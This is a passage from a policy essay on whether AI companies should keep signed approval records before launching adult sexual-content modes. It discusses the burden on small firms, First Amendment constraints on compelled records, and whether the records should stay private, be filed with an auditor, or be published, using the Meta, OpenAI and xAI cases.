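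There is little good evidence on how much of a burden such records would be for a small AI company. Writing the page might take a day, but gathering the evidence behind it would take far more work. Wexcombe needed 40,000 accounts with confirmed ages, and a five-person startup may have no way to get them.

A law could exempt small companies by revenue, as the frontier AI laws in California and New York do for many of their duties. That would work badly for companion apps, because a company with few staff and little revenue can still have many teenage users. Scaling the duty by the number of underage users would work better. For a company with 10,000 underage users, the 12% and 5% figures give 60 teenagers, and the company could reasonably rely on its age-check supplier's tests. Small companies can therefore afford the signature, the exclusions and the date, but not original testing.

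### When a government compels the record

Sexual fiction for adults is mostly lawful speech, and American courts are suspicious of laws that make companies write about the speech they carry. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary block on part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. That part would have required companies to write reports on whether their online services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about harmful content, even though the state would have seen the reports only on request.

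Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court sided with X against another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

Supporters of approval records can answer that most of Wexcombe's page is factual. Courts give governments more freedom to require plain facts about a commercial product, so a law requiring the version, the approver's name, the dates and the retention period would have a fair chance of being upheld. But that answer probably fails for the residual-risk entry, because requiring a company to estimate how many children will reach sexual content, and to say that it accepts this, is close to what the court blocked.

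A state could require only the measured error rate and have its officials do the multiplication. They would get the same 100,000, but no one at the company would have accepted that figure. A company that adopted the record voluntarily, or under a contract with its auditor, would avoid the constitutional problem.

### Who holds the copy

A company could keep the record privately for a fixed period, file a copy with an auditor or regulator, or publish a summary. The table gives estimates of what each option would have revealed in the three main cases, assuming the company filled in the record honestly.

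| Case | Private record | Copy with an auditor or regulator | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's romantic companions | New Mexico could have obtained the approver's name and the reasons for rejecting parental controls, but only through its lawsuit | An outsider would have known in early 2024 that safety staff objected, and what answer they got | Parents would have known at launch that teenagers could use the companions and that there were no parental controls |
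| OpenAI's planned adult mode | Little, unless someone sued; a draft might show the advisers' objections and who shelved the mode | With drafts included, the objections and the error rate in early 2026; otherwise nothing, since the mode never launched | Nothing before launch |
| xAI's Spicy setting | The European Commission could have asked for one page instead of everything about Grok | A missing page would have been visible in August 2025 | Researchers could have tested the list of excluded content against what Grok produced |

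The private record is the cheapest option and the least likely to discourage candour. It also most closely resembles the notebooks that New York police officers kept before 2013. The police department had audited those notebooks from about 2008, and lawyers suing the city argued that the audits showed officers often failed to record the required details.

A company could have internal auditors review its private records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors read unredacted board and committee minutes, looking for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent, and for cases where the company's safety framework had stopped or changed a decision. The auditors would still work for the company, and if they found that the chief executive had overruled everyone, they might have nobody else to tell.

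Filing a copy outside the company solves more of the problems in these cases, because the date is hard to dispute and the company can't lose the only copy. But the auditor has to read it and needs some way to act on a bad answer. The duty to keep a record should begin when a company starts formal review of a mode, because in OpenAI's case a duty that began at launch would have produced no record.

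Published summaries let far more people check a company's claims, but they depend on the company admitting that the rule applies. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only 19 audits appeared in the first six months, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

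Rosenbacke and colleagues combine two of these arrangements. A supervisor reads the full record, while the public learns that it exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. For an adult mode, the public part should also list the types of content excluded and give the error rate, because outsiders can test the exclusions and compare error rates between companies.

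Even this combination could have missed the most harmful launch in the three cases, xAI's December 2025 image editor, if the law covered only modes that users choose to turn on. The duty would have to cover any change that lets a product make sexual content it previously refused to make, even if users don't have to turn it on.
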